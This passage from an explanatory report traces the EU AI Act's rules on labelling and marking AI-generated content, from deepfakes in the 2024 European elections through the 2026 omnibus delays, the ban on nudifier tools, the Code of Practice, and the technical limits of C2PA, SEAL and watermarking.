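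Had Article 50 applied, image generators would have had to put a machine-readable mark in all the pictures. The pictures of imaginary party members would probably also have needed a visible label under the Commission's present reading of the law, because such people could plausibly exist. Salvini's picture of a pregnant man probably would not have needed one, because few viewers would take it for real. Medvedev was very unlikely to add a label.

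The platforms did little to fill the gap. Most of the cases in the study carried no label, and Meta had said in February that it was "not yet possible to identify all AI-generated content". Meta required its users to label realistic video and audio but not images, which were the most common form of AI content in the campaign. Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón accept that detection is difficult, but argue that platforms could at least check what politicians and parties post, by hand if necessary. This seems a fair demand, since the accounts are public and fairly few, and small campaign groups managed to check them. Before the vote, the Commission sent questions about generative AI to eight large platforms and search engines, but by October 2024 it had taken no further action.

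### Votes, and the fears of 2023

None of this shows whether AI content changed anyone's vote. Salvini's first image drew 612,000 views on X, according to DFRLab, but a view only means that the post appeared on a screen. The National Rally won the French vote with about 31.5%, and nobody compared people who had seen its synthetic images with similar people who had not. The images mostly repeated familiar nationalist and anti-Islamic themes, which makes the technology's own effect even harder to isolate. Thorsten Quandt, a communication scholar at the University of Münster whom Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón interviewed, expects generative AI to have some impact without necessarily being a "game-changer". He thinks how easily disinformation takes hold depends a good deal on trust in journalism and the political system.

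The counts are also minimums, because a convincing fake may go undetected. In its report on the elections, the European Commission cites at least 131 undeclared uses of generative AI during the campaign. It also puts AI content at about 4% of the disinformation that fact-checkers examined in the weeks before the vote, compared with 5% in earlier months. That share depends on what fact-checkers choose to examine and can recognise. Still, false stories about the EU rose from 5% of disinformation in January to 15% in May, while AI's share did not rise. Most manipulation used simpler methods, either a real picture with a misleading caption or an obvious edit.

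The fear that deepfakes would deceive voters on a large scale therefore did not come true, as far as anyone could detect. A study from the University of Texas at Austin reached a similar view, according to ANSA's *EP poll not deepfake Armageddon some media predicted* (2024). Its researchers worried more that unlabelled fakes would lead voters to doubt all campaign material, even genuine material. They also found that voluntary agreements had not stopped political deepfakes from spreading, and that governments needed the power to enforce these agreements. Benifei's warning in June 2023 that promises must not replace binding rules held up better than the predictions of mass deception.

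## Delays, a new ban and the start of labelling, July 2024 to December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, less than two months after the European elections, but its labelling duties would not apply for another two years. Benifei returned to Parliament and became co-chair of a working group that monitors how the Commission implements the Act. When the group first met the Commission's AI Office, on 24 October 2024, he said Parliament would press the Commission not to scale down its ambition. Bertuzzi (2024), in *European Parliament to remain 'alert' in AI Act’s early days*, quotes his warning that missteps at this stage might be "disastrous". Benifei was speaking as co-chair about the Act as a whole, and the members' immediate concern was a code of practice for AI models, which is separate from the later code on labelling.

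He returned to AI-generated content at a media conference in New Delhi in February 2025, when the EU's own labelling rules were still 17 months away. According to Bose (2025), in *Member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei*, he said it was "essential to establish transparency rules regarding AI-generated content", both to protect writers, designers and musicians and to stop fake news that could serve disinformation or crime. In Bose's account he did not mention elections. He said other countries need not copy the AI Act, but should share its principles on matters such as transparency.

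In June 2026, Benifei returned to the subject of democracy. Italpress' *IA, Benifei "Rischi per democrazia, serve app Ue per partecipazione cittadini"* (2026) quotes him on the abuse of deepfakes to create disinformation and the need for an EU app for citizens' participation. Six days later, Parliament gave final approval to a law that postponed part of the marking duty he had asked for in 2023.

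### The AI omnibus and the deadline for marks

The Commission had proposed this law, the AI omnibus, on 19 November 2025 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. The law mainly postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The preamble to the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up governance at national level, which had made compliance harder than expected.

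The Commission also wanted to give providers until 2 February 2027, six months after the original date, to add machine-readable marks. The report by Parliament's committees allowed only three months, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). On 26 March 2026 the full Parliament backed a deadline of 2 November by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, as the European Parliament reported. In the deal of 7 May, the negotiators settled on 2 December 2026.

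The extra time covered only systems on the market before 2 August 2026. A company that launched an image generator on 3 August had to mark its output from the first day. Deployers got no extra time for visible labels, probably because adding a caption to a video needs no new technology.

As a result, the duty to add a visible label applied four months before generators already in use had to add a hidden mark. The hidden mark is useful mainly when somebody fails to add the label. Sweden's general election in September 2026 fell within those four months. The extension ended on 2 December, so older generators now have to mark their output too.

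The omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, only six days before the marking duty would otherwise have applied to every generator.

Critics of the omnibus called it a rollback, while supporters called it simplification. In *AI Omnibus deal*, EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, urged Parliament and the Council to reject an agreement that "delays key protections, weakens transparency". Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two negotiators, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and reducing red tape, according to the European Parliament. Both were talking about the whole package. The marking duty was delayed by four months for older systems, and its wording did not change. A short delay was easier to defend for marks than for labels, since the Commission did not publish its code on how to mark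 content until June.

### How the group voted

The S&D had less influence over the omnibus than over the original Act. In January 2026 the internal market committee chose Kokalari, a Swedish member of the European People's Party, as its rapporteur, and the civil liberties committee chose Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew (Agence Europe, *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act*, 2026). McNamara also co-chaired the working group on implementation. Like the other groups without a rapporteur, the S&D had to work through shadow rapporteurs, who follow a file and negotiate on it for their group.

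The committees approved Parliament's position by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. The final vote on 16 June was less united, with 423 members in favour, 57 against and 174 abstaining. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records 114 S&D members in favour, 4 against and 11 abstaining. The group's support, at 88% of those voting, was slightly higher than Renew's, although a Renew member had helped write the text.

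These votes do not show that the group wanted to delay marking, because members had to accept or reject a package that also included a popular ban on AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that, in the debate, the Greens and The Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act, but welcomed the ban. The next day, 35 of the 46 Greens who took part voted for the omnibus. Some S&D members may well have also accepted the delay to get the ban.

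The French Socialists voted differently from most of the group. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, writes that they largely abstained and even voted against the text in the decisive vote on the trilogue agreement. HowTheyVote.eu records only four votes against in the entire S&D on 16 June, so at most four French Socialists can have opposed the text that day.

### The ban on "nudifiers"

The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent. The press usually calls the second kind "nudifiers". The Commission had not proposed the ban. It followed a scandal over such images made with the chatbot Grok.

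Several institutions and groups can claim credit for the ban on nudifiers. Renew Europe's *AI omnibus deal puts an end to nudifiers* (2026) describes it as Renew's amendment, while Greens/EFA trace it to one of their own. Stieffatre's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* reports that Parliament's negotiators followed the Council's example when they added the ban to their draft in March.

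Providers can break the ban by selling a system intended to produce such material, or by selling an ordinary image generator without adequate safeguards when users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain the material from it. The European Union's text suggests safeguards such as filtering the output, training the model to refuse and cleaning the training data. The safeguards need not be perfect, but they should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or make it less likely. If people find a way round them, the provider has to respond.

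Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. For intimate images of adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions, not cartoons. It also allows such images for medical uses or when the person shown has explicitly agreed.

The ban differs from the labelling rule in Article 50, which permits almost any deepfake as long as its audience can find out that it is artificial. A label can work for a fake speech by a minister, because viewers who know it is fake have little reason to believe it. But it does little for the victim of a fake intimate video, as Łabuz, who wanted an outright ban on pornographic deepfakes, had argued.

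The omnibus gives him much of what he asked for. The Act's exemption for private users presumably still covers a person who makes such an image, though other laws may apply. But the tool's provider now has to prevent the image from being easy to make. Benifei and Tudorache proposed something similar in April 2022: high-risk requirements for systems that produce deepfakes of real people. Their proposal would also have covered political deepfakes, which the new ban leaves to the labelling rules. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, when the extension for marking also ended.

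### The Code of Practice and 2 August 2026

In June 2026 the Commission published a Code of Practice with steps for meeting Article 50. Six independent experts drafted it, with contributions from more than 180 companies, associations, academics and others, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. One section covers how providers can make AI-generated content detectable by software, and the other covers how deployers can label deepfakes and unreviewed AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

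The Code is voluntary. Once the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have approved it as adequate, companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the law. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must find its own way to show that it meets them. The Code leaves questions about the scope of the law to the Commission's guidelines. The hardest is when an edited photograph becomes a deepfake, and the guidelines treat this largely case by case.

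Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that the transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The duties on chatbots and visible labels applied in full, but only new generators had to add marks.

Some news reports described the change in much the same broad terms as the S&D Group had used in March 2024. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Made by AI?* (2026) said that any image or text created with AI must carry a label, so that Europeans would know immediately whether content was real. Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026) was almost as broad. Constantin was more accurate, tying the rule to content that could pass for real. A voter who believes the broad version may take an unlabelled picture for a genuine one, when it could easily be a deepfake posted by a private person who had no duty to label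 it.

Platforms may fill part of this gap. Constantin mentions that YouTube had already begun to label AI videos automatically, whether or not their creators disclose the use of AI. Such labels also cover videos from the private users whom Article 50 leaves out.

It is too early to judge enforcement, because the duty to mark has applied to most generators for only a few days. National authorities do much of the supervision, and the EU gave delays in setting up national governance as one reason for passing the omnibus. Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reports experts' warning, made before the start date, that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine the rules.

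### Whether the marks survive

The Commission paid for a study of this problem, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026). Fritz reviewed the available techniques against the requirements of Article 50 and found that several looked promising, but none was a complete solution in every context. He finished the manuscript in October 2025, before most of the events described here.

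Signed metadata, the method behind the C2PA standard, is the most secure in theory. The generator computes a hash, a short code derived from the image's data, and stores it with a note that AI made the image. The provider then signs both with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that neither has changed, and forging the signature is practically impossible.

Ordinary handling of a picture can easily break this method, even when no one means to deceive. If someone crops an image and saves it again in software that does not support the standard, the signature disappears or no longer matches. Many platforms also remove metadata to save space or protect privacy. Fritz notes that a C2PA record often exceeds 10 kilobytes and is sometimes larger than the picture it describes, which gives image hosts a good reason to discard it.

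Fritz suggests that a platform could then show the image as "source unverifiable". This notice would be accurate but not very informative, because it would also apply to the vast number of genuine photographs that never had a signature.

A surviving signature shows who signed the record and that the record is intact, but C2PA does not require anyone to check that the information is true. It even accepts certificates that have expired or been revoked. This may be worse for an election than a missing mark, because a fake with a valid record describing it as a camera photograph could be more convincing than one with no record. C2PA's backers are developing lists of trusted signers, which should reduce this risk but will not remove it.

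Fritz also discusses a simpler alternative called SEAL, which signs the metadata already in a file and publishes the keys through the domain name system. Its signatures are much smaller, and checking one does not reveal to a company which picture someone is viewing. But Adobe has already built C2PA into Photoshop, and Google has announced it for search and advertising. If providers split between the two standards, every platform will have to read both, which is the kind of fragmentation experts quoted by Euronews feared.

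Defenders of marking reply that no single mark has to survive everything. Fritz treats the techniques as complementary and says a robust system may combine marks with detection after the fact. A watermark remains when a social network strips the metadata. If heavy editing damages the watermark too, software can still look for traces that generators tend to leave in their images, without help from whoever made them.

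Using several layers protects well against accidental loss, because an ordinary crop or a platform's compression is unlikely to defeat them all at once. It is much weaker against someone who sets out to deceive voters, because that person can pick an open-source generator and switch off its marks, leaving only the last layer, detection. This kind of detection gives only an estimate, and a campaign accused of faking a video on that basis will deny it.

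Fritz did not cover text watermarking, which caused a public row in the summer of 2026. A text watermark typically nudges a model's choice among suitable words so that the passage contains a statistical pattern that software can find. According to Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), many people were upset when Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explained how it marks text, even though Google appeared to have been doing something similar with Gemini.

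The objection in that title has some force. The duty to mark text applies even without an intention to deceive, so a person who asks a chatbot to summarise a report gets marked text just as a propagandist does, and others may hold the mark against them. But the breadth is deliberate. A provider cannot know what users will do with text they copy, so a duty to mark only deceptive text would be nearly unworkable. In March 2024, Benifei presented this breadth as an achievement, saying that all AI-generated content would be clearly indicated.
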